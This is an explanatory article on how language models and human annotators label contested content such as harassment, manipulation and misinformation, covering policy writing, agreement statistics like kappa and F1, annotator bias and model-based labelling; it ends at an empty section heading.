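# Teaching language models to recognise manipulation, harassment and misinformation

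## What these classifiers do and why their concepts are disputed

Content moderation is the work of finding posts, comments and messages that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Social networks, forums and AI companies receive far more text than people can read, so they often use a classifier for the first pass. A classifier is software that assigns a label, such as "harassment" or "not harassment", to a piece of content. Increasingly, the classifier is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Whichever system assigns them, the labels are hard to apply because people disagree about what manipulation, harassment, hate speech and misinformation are, and a sentence that fits one of these labels today may be harmless tomorrow.

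The same words can be a threat or a joke depending on their context. *Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) uses the tweet "U r going to jail" to illustrate how annotators, the people who label examples for training or testing, come to disagree. The tweet comes from a collection in which five annotators judged each tweet offensive or not. It is a threat if a landlord sends it to a tenant who has complained about the damp, but a joke if a friend sends it to someone who has just confessed to eating the office cake. A woman who posts it because an officer shouted it at her brother is quoting, and probably complaining. If the target is a minister on trial, the tweet is a prediction. The rest of the conversation matters too, since the thirtieth such message in an evening is different from the first. The judgement also depends on the policy, the written rule that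 sets out what counts as a violation and what is exempt. The landlord's message would stay up under a policy that bans only threats of violence, but come down under one that bans intimidation.

### Word lists, labelled examples, written instructions

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at the audio company Spotify, traces how engineers came to build classifiers in three main ways. Keyword filters and hash-matching came first. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known banned files. Both methods catch exact matches but miss content that has been slightly altered. A keyword filter will miss every version of the tweet above unless its list includes "jail", in which case it will flag them all, along with a good deal of court reporting.

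Later models learn from labelled examples. Annotators read guidelines and label a large number of posts, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its labels resemble theirs. Models such as Google's BERT, which represent each word according to the words around it, were much better at recognising sarcasm and coded language. The guidelines affect the model only through the labels, so when the platform changes a rule, somebody ought to relabel the old examples. Palla and colleagues observe that this is often impractical.

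In the newest approach, the platform gives a general-purpose language model its rules in writing. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) tested this in *Watch Your Language*, using 95 communities on the discussion site Reddit, each with its own moderators and rules. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (a 2023 model, long since superseded) a community's description, its numbered rules and a comment. The model returned a yes or no on removal, the rules broken, a severity score from 1 to 5 and an explanation. They used the same model for all 95 communities, without training it for any of them. It matched the human moderators' decisions about 82% of the time on a forum about films, but only 38% of the time, worse than a coin toss, on a forum where scientists answer questions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the poor result to how much outside knowledge those moderators bring to a decision.

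They used prompting. A prompt is the text given to a language model at the time of use: here the policy, any examples, and the content to judge. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect lasts only as long as the text is there, and a policy team can get different decisions within minutes by editing a sentence. Fine-tuning is further training, on examples of the task, that does change the weights. Its effect persists without instructions in the prompt, and undoing it takes more training. People tend to confuse the two when examples are involved. Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, and using none is called zero-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting is still prompting because the weights stay the same.

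Fine-tuning and prompting can be combined. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two freely downloadable models that the company had fine-tuned to better follow whatever policy a developer puts in the prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as "trained to reason from a provided policy". Such systems are usually called policy-conditioned models. Fine-tuning towards one fixed list of harms can have nearly the opposite effect. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, on posts from the social network Bluesky. It did far worse than the general model it was built on, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

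The older methods are still useful. According to the trade outlet TechInformed, OpenAI reported that its new models beat its larger ones on an internal test, but conceded that classifiers trained on large labelled sets can still do better on some complex risks. Majumdar and colleagues report that Bluesky uses an outside vendor's software to apply the labels for pornography, nudity, gore and self-harm, while human moderators apply the labels "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

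That division of labour looks sensible, and the research literature is similarly uneven. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies of hate-speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 55.4% used the newer language-model architectures, while only 30.4% fully addressed hate that is implied rather than stated.

### What makes a concept contested

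Rudeness is harder to classify than nudity, and much of the reason is in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a lecture by the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956). Two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera still agree on what "painted in oils" means, so examining the paint will settle the question. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they can agree on every fact about the canvas and keep arguing, because their dispute is over the proper use of the term.

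Gallie claims that some disputes of this second kind never end but are still genuine, and are "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". He illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whoever plays the game best. One team has perfected speed, another direction, another spin. Every team learned the game from the same admired model, and each can point to real features of that model's play that its own style continues. No general principle ranks speed above direction. Yet a dazzling display of fast bowling may win over a wavering supporter of the straight bowlers and leave the others slightly shaken, which would make no sense if each side were merely reporting its tastes.

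Gallie sets out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and the first five define the idea. The concept must credit someone with a valued achievement. That achievement must have several parts that people can rank in different orders without absurdity, and it must stay open to revision in circumstances nobody can foresee. Each side must know that others contest its use of the concept, and have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie adds the other two conditions because a critic could reply that the sides are just using one name for different concepts. All sides must trace their use to a shared exemplar, and it must be plausible that the competition between them sustains or improves on the exemplar's achievement.

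Harassment only partly fits Gallie's list. He was writing about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, which people want to be credited with, and people don't compete to be recognised as the best example of a harasser. Applying his account to moderation therefore extends it, and the last condition is the weakest fit. The middle conditions fit well. Harassment has several parts (repetition, unwantedness, severity, the power of one person over another, the effect on the target), reasonable people weigh them differently, and new forms of it keep appearing. Moderation needs only a looser definition, in which a concept is contested if competent, informed people dispute its proper application.

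Gallie also mentions that a philosopher might propose a meaning that the parties to such a dispute could agree to conform to. A platform does roughly this when it publishes a policy, except that it can enforce the meaning it proposes. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words of policy for Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta, and about 21,000 of Meta's words are details of enforcement. A policy doesn't settle what harassment is, but it gives a classifier a more definite standard, because people agree much more often on whether a message breaks Meta's harassment rule than on whether it is harassment.

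### Three different reasons a case is hard

Two moderators may label the same message differently because the concept is contested, because the rule is vague, or because the message lacks the facts needed to apply the rule. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell which of these is the reason.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a message is manipulative. A man writes to his sister, "After everything I did when Mum died, you can't come to one dinner?" Suppose every reader knows that he did help, that he is hurt and that he wants her to come. Some will call the message guilt-tripping and therefore manipulation, while others will call it an honest statement of a grievance. More information would not settle the disagreement, because rival definitions of manipulation classify messages like this differently. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer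 and colleagues, 2026) gives "I hate boomers" as a parallel from hate speech. The meaning is plain, but people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech at all.

A harassment policy that forbids "repeatedly contacting someone who has asked you to stop" is vague. If a user sends two more messages after the request, five months apart, moderators who agree on what harassment is and have the complete log may still not know whether two is "repeatedly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the usual test, that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases such as this one. The platform can fix the problem by specifying a number and a period, though the choice will be somewhat arbitrary.

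Rules can be unclear even when every word in them is familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses Garner v Burr, an English case from 1951 about a regulation that required pneumatic tyres on "vehicles" and a chicken coop that somebody had put on wheels. The magistrates and the Lord Chief Justice all knew what "vehicle" meant. They disagreed about what the regulation required, and the answer might have been different again under a tax on vehicles. Something similar happened when Majumdar and colleagues gave the same Bluesky policy to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and asked for the passages that supported each decision. On posts that Gemma labelled "rude" and Qwen labelled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. (A model's stated reason need not be what produced its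 answer, so this is suggestive only.)

Misinformation is the clearest example of the missing-facts problem. "The polling station on Mill Road is closed" may be true at midnight and false at noon. Nobody disputes that a false claim about where to vote is misinformation, and a rule against it can be precise. The text doesn't include the town or the time, though one phone call would settle whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same general distinction between borderline cases that no inquiry could resolve and the far more common ones that one method can't settle but another could. Khurana and colleagues mention a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the sentence alone does not reveal.

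The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. A vague rule has to be rewritten, while a missing fact can be looked up or supplied by giving the classifier the whole conversation. When people disagree about the concept itself, someone with authority has to pick a side and record honestly that they did. A better model doesn't directly help with any of these problems.

To estimate how common each cause is, Sandri and colleagues had a trained linguist assign a main cause to each of 1,518 tweets on which the five annotators had split three to two. She put 996 down to subjectivity (the annotator's own beliefs, or tolerance for swearing and menace), 302 to ambiguity such as sarcasm and wordplay, 218 to missing information and 2 to carelessness. The share for subjectivity, about two thirds, is probably too high, because the tweets were about Covid-19, Black Lives Matter and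 an American election, and the linguist inferred personal bias largely from the divisiveness of the topic. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, most often subjectivity together with missing information. "U r going to jail" was put down to subjectivity, though some of the annotators would surely have agreed if they had known who sent it to whom. The scheme also had no category for vague rules, so a tweet that divided people because "offensive" was too loose a standard had to be put down to another cause. Other schemes do include vague rules. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), for example, lists unclear task descriptions as one of four main causes of disagreement in labelling toxic comments. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this work, finds that the existing lists of causes mostly suit the particular task they were designed for.

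Some disagreements between annotators disappear when they review their answers, so a low score for inter-annotator agreement, which measures how consistently annotators give the same labels, does not by itself show that they see the matter differently. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators read Reddit comments within their conversations and recorded what each one implied. One comment blamed President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism and doubted that the 2023 earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator recorded an implication about harm to Muslim Turks and the other two recorded criticism of Erdoğan or his government, but on reflection they accepted that all three answers were correct. The annotators reviewed 47 English comments like this. Their original answers had been identical for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected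 slips and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% on every question. They were reviewing their own answers, on a small set of comments where they already agreed that something toxic was implied, but the increase is too large to dismiss easily.

### Counting the errors

Once somebody has fixed the correct labels, measuring a classifier is arithmetic. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 Bluesky posts at random, labelled them by hand and found 2.7% unsafe. That share is the base rate: how much of all content really breaks the rule. They then gave Google's Gemini 3.5 the full policy and compared its labels with theirs. Scaled up to 10,000 posts, the rates they published come to roughly this:

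| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 181 | 89 | 270 |
| Harmless | 148 | 9,582 | 9,730 |
| Total | 329 | 9,671 | 10,000 |

The 148 harmless posts that the model flagged are false positives, and the 89 harmful ones it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, here 181 out of 329, or 0.55. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags, here 181 out of 270, or 0.67. Users can lose harmless posts when precision is low and receive abuse that nobody removed when recall is low.

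F1 folds the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.5 has an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.60. Bluesky's own moderation system shows why a harmonic mean is used. On the random posts, it had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, meaning that all its flags were correct but it caught only 12% of what it should have flagged. An ordinary average of the two figures would be 0.56, but its F1 is 0.22 because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading here. Gemini 3.5 and Bluesky's system both score about 97.6%, and a program that flagged nothing would score 97.3%.

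These numbers are uncertain because 2.7% of 1,000 posts is only 27 posts, so a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points. The general pattern is more reliable. When harmful content is rare, even a small error rate on harmless posts produces many false positives. The same model, Gemini 3.5, applying the same policy, had a precision of 0.88 on a different set of 1,000 posts, all of which Bluesky had already labelled and 83.7% of which the researchers judged unsafe. These posts also differed in kind, but most of the improvement is what one would expect from the higher share of harmful posts.

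A precision figure means little without the base rate, the share of content that breaks the rule. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on equal numbers of removed and untouched comments, and reported a median precision of 83% and a median recall of 40% across 95 communities. A classifier with exactly those figures wrongly flags about 8% of harmless comments. If only 2.7% of content broke the rule, it would catch 108 of the 270 violations in 10,000 items and wrongly flag nearly 800 harmless ones, a precision of about 12%. This illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast for Reddit, since the medians may not describe any single community. The balance between missed violations and false flags can also change while the rule stays the same. The 83% and 40% medians are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. With the same prompts and comments, the March version had a precision of 75% and a recall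 of 63%.

All of these measures assume a correct label, but for a contested concept someone has to decide what that label is. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers labelled every post and a third broke ties. Of the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, they judged about one in six to be safe, and the table counts each of those as a false positive for Bluesky. Some were presumably mistakes, but in other cases Bluesky and the outside researchers may have interpreted Bluesky's rule differently.

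## Writing the rule and labelling examples

People who build a classifier for a contested concept have to decide what its labels should record before anyone labels a post. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to label data for natural language processing (NLP). In prescriptive annotation, the organisers write one rule and every annotator applies it, whatever they privately think of the post. In descriptive annotation, the organisers ask annotators for their own opinions and keep the whole range of answers, as in a survey.

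A platform that wants to enforce a policy needs prescriptive labels, both to teach a model the policy and to test whether the model follows it. These labels reveal little about what users find hateful, because the annotators set their own opinions aside. Descriptive labels can show that one group of users minds a kind of comment more than another group does. A developer can also use them to estimate how many users would accept a decision, or to train a model that predicts how different people would judge a post. Descriptive labels are a poor basis for training a model to enforce a policy, because the annotators weren't applying one.

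Some datasets leave it unclear whether annotators should apply one rule or give their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues looked at 11 English collections of hate speech and abuse, and could not clearly place two of them. One of these gave annotators a list of 11 criteria for hate speech, including whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag. Annotators have to decide for themselves which hashtags are problematic, yet their answers are recorded as if the criteria had decided it. Most collections then reduce the answers to a single label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority, 27 that use extra annotators and eight that use a meeting. A majority vote makes sense if everyone was applying one rule, because the minority has probably misread it. If the annotators were giving opinions, the vote discards some of the opinions the organisers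 set out to collect.

Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to show how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 annotators in the UK into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third group answered the same question as the second, but had only a short definition, which said that the post must be abusive and must target a protected group or its members. On average, two members of the same group gave the same answer 73.9% of the time in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third.

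The short definition therefore did no better than asking for opinions. The first and third groups also disagreed about mostly the same posts, which suggests that people with only a definition fall back on their own views. Earlier annotators had split two to one on all 200 tweets, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary posts.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Percentages like these are flattering, because two people who label at random will often agree, especially if both of them pass most posts as harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 messages, each flags 20 as harassment, and 12 of the flagged messages are the same:

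| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A does not flag | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 messages, so observed agreement is 0.84. If each had picked 20 messages at random, the chance that both would flag a given message is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance that neither would is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.68. Kappa is the improvement on chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

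kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa depends heavily on how often the annotators flag anything. Suppose they still agree on 84 messages out of 100. If each flags 50, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.68. If each flags 10, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.11. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) lists this sensitivity to skewed data among the long-standing criticisms of such measures. Kappas for rare and common harms are therefore not directly comparable.

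Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators. On that measure, the three groups in the hate-speech experiment scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15, a much wider gap than in the percentages. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, and 0.27 for GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled by emotion. By a common convention, 0.46 is moderate and 0.27 is low. Another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works even when some labels are missing.

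None of these agreement scores measures whether the labels are right. Twenty annotators who all apply a bad rule in the same way will score 1. In descriptive work, a low score isn't necessarily a bad sign, since it may only mean that people hold different opinions.

### Making the rule precise

The second group's guidelines made the difference in that experiment, so a good deal depends on how people write them. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, use a format with four parts: a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the policy, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They wrote their policies to train CoPE, a small policy-conditioned model from the company Zentropi. In this format, the rule against "repeatedly contacting someone who has asked you to stop" might look like this:

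| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | Unwanted contact means sending messages to a person who has asked the sender to stop. |
| Violations | Three or more messages within 30 days of the request; any message in which the sender mentions using a new account to get round a block. |
| Exceptions | Messages about children the two people share, or about a court case between them; one reply acknowledging the request. |
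| Borderline examples | Two messages five months apart: no violation. Three messages in one minute that together make up a single sentence: count as one message, no violation. |

Two moderators with the whole log will now usually reach the same answer. The last example covers people who send each clause as a separate message, since someone who writes "three messages" is unlikely to be thinking of them. The rule still has gaps, such as whether "lol stop" counts as a request in the way that "Please stop messaging me" clearly does. The policy will need another borderline example once that case turns up.

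Splitting one question into several can also help. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts and wanted to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. A pilot group given a single question reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. The researchers then asked whether a comment referred to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy, and separately whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for example through hostility or stereotypes. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in the next pilot and 0.43 in the main round. That is a different measure, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the agreement is still moderate. The split also showed that hostility was harder to judge, since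 annotators agreed less about it (0.43 to 0.49) than about whether a comment mentioned immigrants (0.57 to 0.59).

A single overall score can hide disagreement about individual criteria and overlap between categories. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a routine check for both before anyone fixes the final labels. Annotators answer a yes-or-no question for every criterion in the rule. For each criterion, the researchers then look only at items where at least one annotator said yes, because otherwise a rare criterion will seem reliable just because everyone agrees that it is usually absent. If annotators often disagree on those items, either the criterion is unclear or people legitimately differ about it. If two criteria often apply to the same items, the categories overlap.

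Rair and colleagues tried this on commercial documents, where experts had wanted to sort each sentence into one of four categories by the kind of persuasive claim it made, if any. A few criteria caused most of the split votes, and nearly half of the sentences that met any criterion fitted more than one category. Clearer definitions won't remove that overlap. Moderation has the same problem when a message is both a threat and hate speech, and the platform must either allow two labels or state which one takes priority.

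### Binocular labelling

The author of a policy is badly placed to find its gaps, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. Chakrabarti and colleagues look for gaps by rewording the policy and seeing which labels change. They call the procedure binocular labelling, and it works as follows:

1. People write a policy.
2. A language model (they used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from 2024) rewrites it, changing as much of the wording as possible while keeping the meaning, style, format and length. People then tidy up any odd phrasing.
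3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, labels the same posts twice, once under each version.
4. People set aside every post that received the same label both times. They read only the mismatches and decide which label is more faithful to the original policy.
5. They revise the policy to deal with the cases that caused trouble, then produce a new rewording and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

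After the last round, people correct the remaining discrepancies by hand.

Suppose the original policy forbids "repeatedly" contacting someone and the reworded one forbids "persistently" contacting them. The tool might flag a pair of messages under the first version and pass the same pair under the second. The problem is then probably the wording of the policy, since the messages didn't change.

F1 normally compares a classifier's labels with the correct ones. Here it compares two versions' labels, using one set as the standard. Swapping the versions exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. The score is demanding because it ignores posts that neither version flags. The two annotators in the kappa example agreed on 84% of messages, but their F1 is only 0.60. To reach 0.90, they would need to have 18 flagged messages in common instead of 12.

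The procedure saves people from reading most of the posts, but it can't catch a mistake that both versions share. If GPT-4 misunderstands an exception in both wordings of the policy, the labels will match and nobody will look at them. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a sufficiently clear policy as one on which human readers would agree at 0.9, but the procedure measures agreement between two runs of one tool. Reading a random sample of the matching posts would help guard against this with little extra work.

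A related method compares how several models apply the same wording. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models apply an early codebook (a written set of labelling rules) to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts labelled some of the remarks on which the models strongly disagreed and gave their reasons, which a language model used to revise the codebook. Models using the revised codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for models using a codebook that the experts had refined in weekly meetings over six months. Perhaps the experts didn't write down everything they worked out in those meetings. Expert judgement was still needed, because two automatic methods that revised the codebook without expert labels did worse than the early codebook.

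Chakrabarti and colleagues kept their rules precise by avoiding any that depend on an author's intention or on whether a claim is true, because applying such rules requires outside information or subjective interpretation. They also kept to English text and yes-or-no labels. Their policies cover hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and incivility towards other people in a conversation, but not misinformation or manipulation. Neither could easily have qualified, because a rule on misinformation has to mention truth and many definitions of manipulation mention what the manipulator is trying to achieve. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that very subjective categories may never reach the required 0.9, but suggest that the requirement is still useful because it forces people to state their criteria.

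A rule can also become so precise that it no longer describes the harm. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes this as a tension between reliability (different readers get the same result) and validity (the result captures the intended concept). Counting how often a keyword appears is perfectly reliable but usually a bad measure of anything a researcher cares about. The rule on unwanted contact has a similar weakness, since a stalker who waits 31 days before writing again doesn't break it. A platform has to decide how many such cases it will tolerate for the sake of consistency.

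### How labels vary with the annotator

When organisers ask for opinions, the labels depend on whom they ask. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, including one whose writer dislikes Black doctors and calls this just a preference. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Conservatives also rated them as less racist (−0.44), while people who believed that hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Conservatives were more likely to find posts in African American English toxic.

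The annotators' own race mattered less. Black annotators rated the five prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Fifteen hand-picked posts can exaggerate a pattern, so Sap and colleagues also had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The link with racist beliefs remained, but several other links weakened.

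Ethnicity made a larger difference in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which examines labels for sexism in tweets. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for a Black annotator as for a White one, and 0.46 times as high for a Latino annotator as for a White one. If a White annotator had a 20% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have about a 58% chance and a Latino annotator about 10%. Gender and age made no significant difference, and the tweet's content mattered more than the annotator's demographics.

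*Who and What?* by Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyses more than 205,000 labels from four English datasets and weakens the case for simple claims about annotators' identity. Each annotator labels many posts, so an analysis that ignores this can mistake the habits of a few harsh annotators for those of a whole group. When Maurer and colleagues gave every annotator and every post a separate baseline, most of the effects of demographic traits alone disappeared. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself.

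Combinations of characteristics did affect ratings. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. In another, women may have given higher toxicity ratings to posts containing slurs about prostitution. When Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's annotators into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their statistical method pushes small effects towards zero, so some of the effects that didn't appear in both may be real but small.

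Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos find more support for group differences, but they ask a narrower question. They look for polarised comments, on which the ratings form separate camps instead of clustering around one value, and find that gender and race consistently help to explain the camps. Both results can be true, because if women rate one comment higher than men do and another lower, the differences cancel out in an average over the whole dataset. On some comments, however, no grouping of the available annotators explained the camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that a reliable analysis needs up to 20 annotators per comment, but many datasets have three to five.

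Labels also depend on the labeller's expertise. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a finding by Waseem that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both groups have had training. In the TikTok study, a specialist relabelled 120 comments and agreed with the crowd's majority label at a kappa of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.47 between pairs of crowd workers. The majority label of several amateurs may therefore be a reasonable substitute for an expert's label when both follow the same rule.

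Researchers often can't check who labelled a dataset. According to *Web(er) of Hate*, 78 of the datasets it covers, more than half, report nothing about their annotators' demographics. Some newer datasets record a great deal, and *Beyond Consensus* lists an Indonesian one that records annotators' religion, disability and presidential vote. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions, so their results don't show how much identity affects people applying a detailed rule. The effect should be smaller, but Röttger and colleagues point to earlier work in which careful instructions reduced but didn't eliminate racial bias in hate-speech labels.

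### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of this labelling, and recent ones agree with careful people about as well as careful people agree with each other. Nakamura and two colleagues, all doctoral students, chose one concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. They labelled the texts independently, as did 165 crowd workers and 13 models ranging from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All the models except one older, weaker one agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less.

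The models also tended to disagree on the same texts that divided the students, and clarifying a vague codebook made both people and capable models agree more. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and a model differ, nobody should assume that the person is right. The evidence is limited because it comes from political texts rather than harassment, and because GPT-5.5 helped to draft the codebooks, which might have made them easier for models to follow. The main findings still held for three studies with original, more detailed codebooks.

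A model's labels can agree well with people's on average and still be slanted on particular subjects. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on each set and tested them against human judgements. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better with three of the four underlying models, mainly because there were many more of those labels. On comments about border control, however, GPT-5.2 found hostility more often than people did, by 49 percentage points. The other model and prompt combinations had a similar problem, so classifiers trained on such labels might suppress ordinary political argument.

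The wording of the task affected the model's labels, as it had people's. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a single question, it labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant. With the two separate questions, the figure fell to 34%, almost exactly the human rate. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong, with 11% to 30% of their errors made at a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only the uncertain cases to a moderator would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

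Models also disagree with each other about how to label the same examples. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares different models' labels for BeaverTails, a dataset for AI safety training and testing, and finds that any two models, even from the same family, conflict on 10% to 20% of samples. The choice of annotator model therefore affects how the rule works in practice, even if its wording stays the same.

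The choice can also change the conclusions of a study. A researcher might use a model to label posts and then test whether insults increased after an election. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that, for 94.4% of the tested hypotheses with no real effect, some combination of model and prompt could produce a false finding. The risk was no lower for tasks on which people agreed well. Committing to a model and prompt in advance can reduce the risk, but the chosen combination may still produce a false finding.

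Models are less suitable when the aim is to collect a range of opinions. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small Llama and Qwen models on four moderation datasets. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. Lai and colleagues also report that the models were least similar to young men from Sub-Saharan Africa, although these were the largest group of annotators in the comparison dataset. The difference was small and did not hold for every model when both sides of the comparison came from that dataset.

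Lai and colleagues cite earlier research on a more general problem, that models give less varied answers than people do, even when a prompt tells them to play different characters. Twenty runs of a model therefore can't replace twenty people for finding out what people think. The lack of variety matters much less when the model is applying a fixed rule.

### Disagreement as error and as information

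Researchers used to assume that every item had one correct label and that disagreement was noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how that changed. Aroyo and Welty argued that annotators often disagree because an item is ambiguous. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then showed that when people judge whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement persists as more people answer, which random mistakes alone would not explain. Plank called this "human label variation". Supporters of perspectivism want datasets to preserve annotators' separate opinions, and not only for the most subjective tasks.

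Each view is right about some of the disagreement, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate the parts. Their basic model treats a label as a measurement with three sources of error:

observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + the annotator's steady tendency + a momentary lapse

Annotators who check factual claims can make mistakes for different reasons. Two competent people may both misjudge an ambiguous claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. Someone without medical knowledge may get a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures wrong every time. A tired annotator may correctly accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then reject the same claim an hour later. Asking people to label some items twice helps to identify lapses like this, because a lapse usually won't recur and a real opinion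 usually will.

A second version of the model allows the right answer to differ between annotators instead of assuming a single true label. Chew and colleagues tested their approach on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another and found evidence of difficulty, steady tendencies, lapses and differences in interpretation. They also offer a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several individual ones. Their experiment did not cover harassment, but harassment labels would probably vary more between annotators than these judgements do.

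The best argument for removing disagreement between annotators is fairness to users. Two people who send the same message in the same circumstances should get the same decision, which requires one rule. Under one rule, a disagreement means an annotator has misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and the organisers can fix either problem. Keeping every opinion is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators to get a representative picture of what people believe about a single post.

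The best argument for keeping annotators' disagreements is that the majority may not know enough to label a post correctly. Suppose a post contains a coded insult that only members of the targeted group recognise, and one of its five annotators belongs to that group. A majority vote will label the post harmless, and adding more annotators in the same proportions won't help. The dissenting label is the only sign in the data that the majority is wrong, and it is lost if the organisers keep only the majority label.

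This is a reason for a platform to collect opinions while it decides what to prohibit, and then to ask annotators to apply the resulting rule. It should keep each annotator's labels at both stages, which takes almost no extra effort. Some developers train models on the full range of labels.

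## Putting the rule into a prompt

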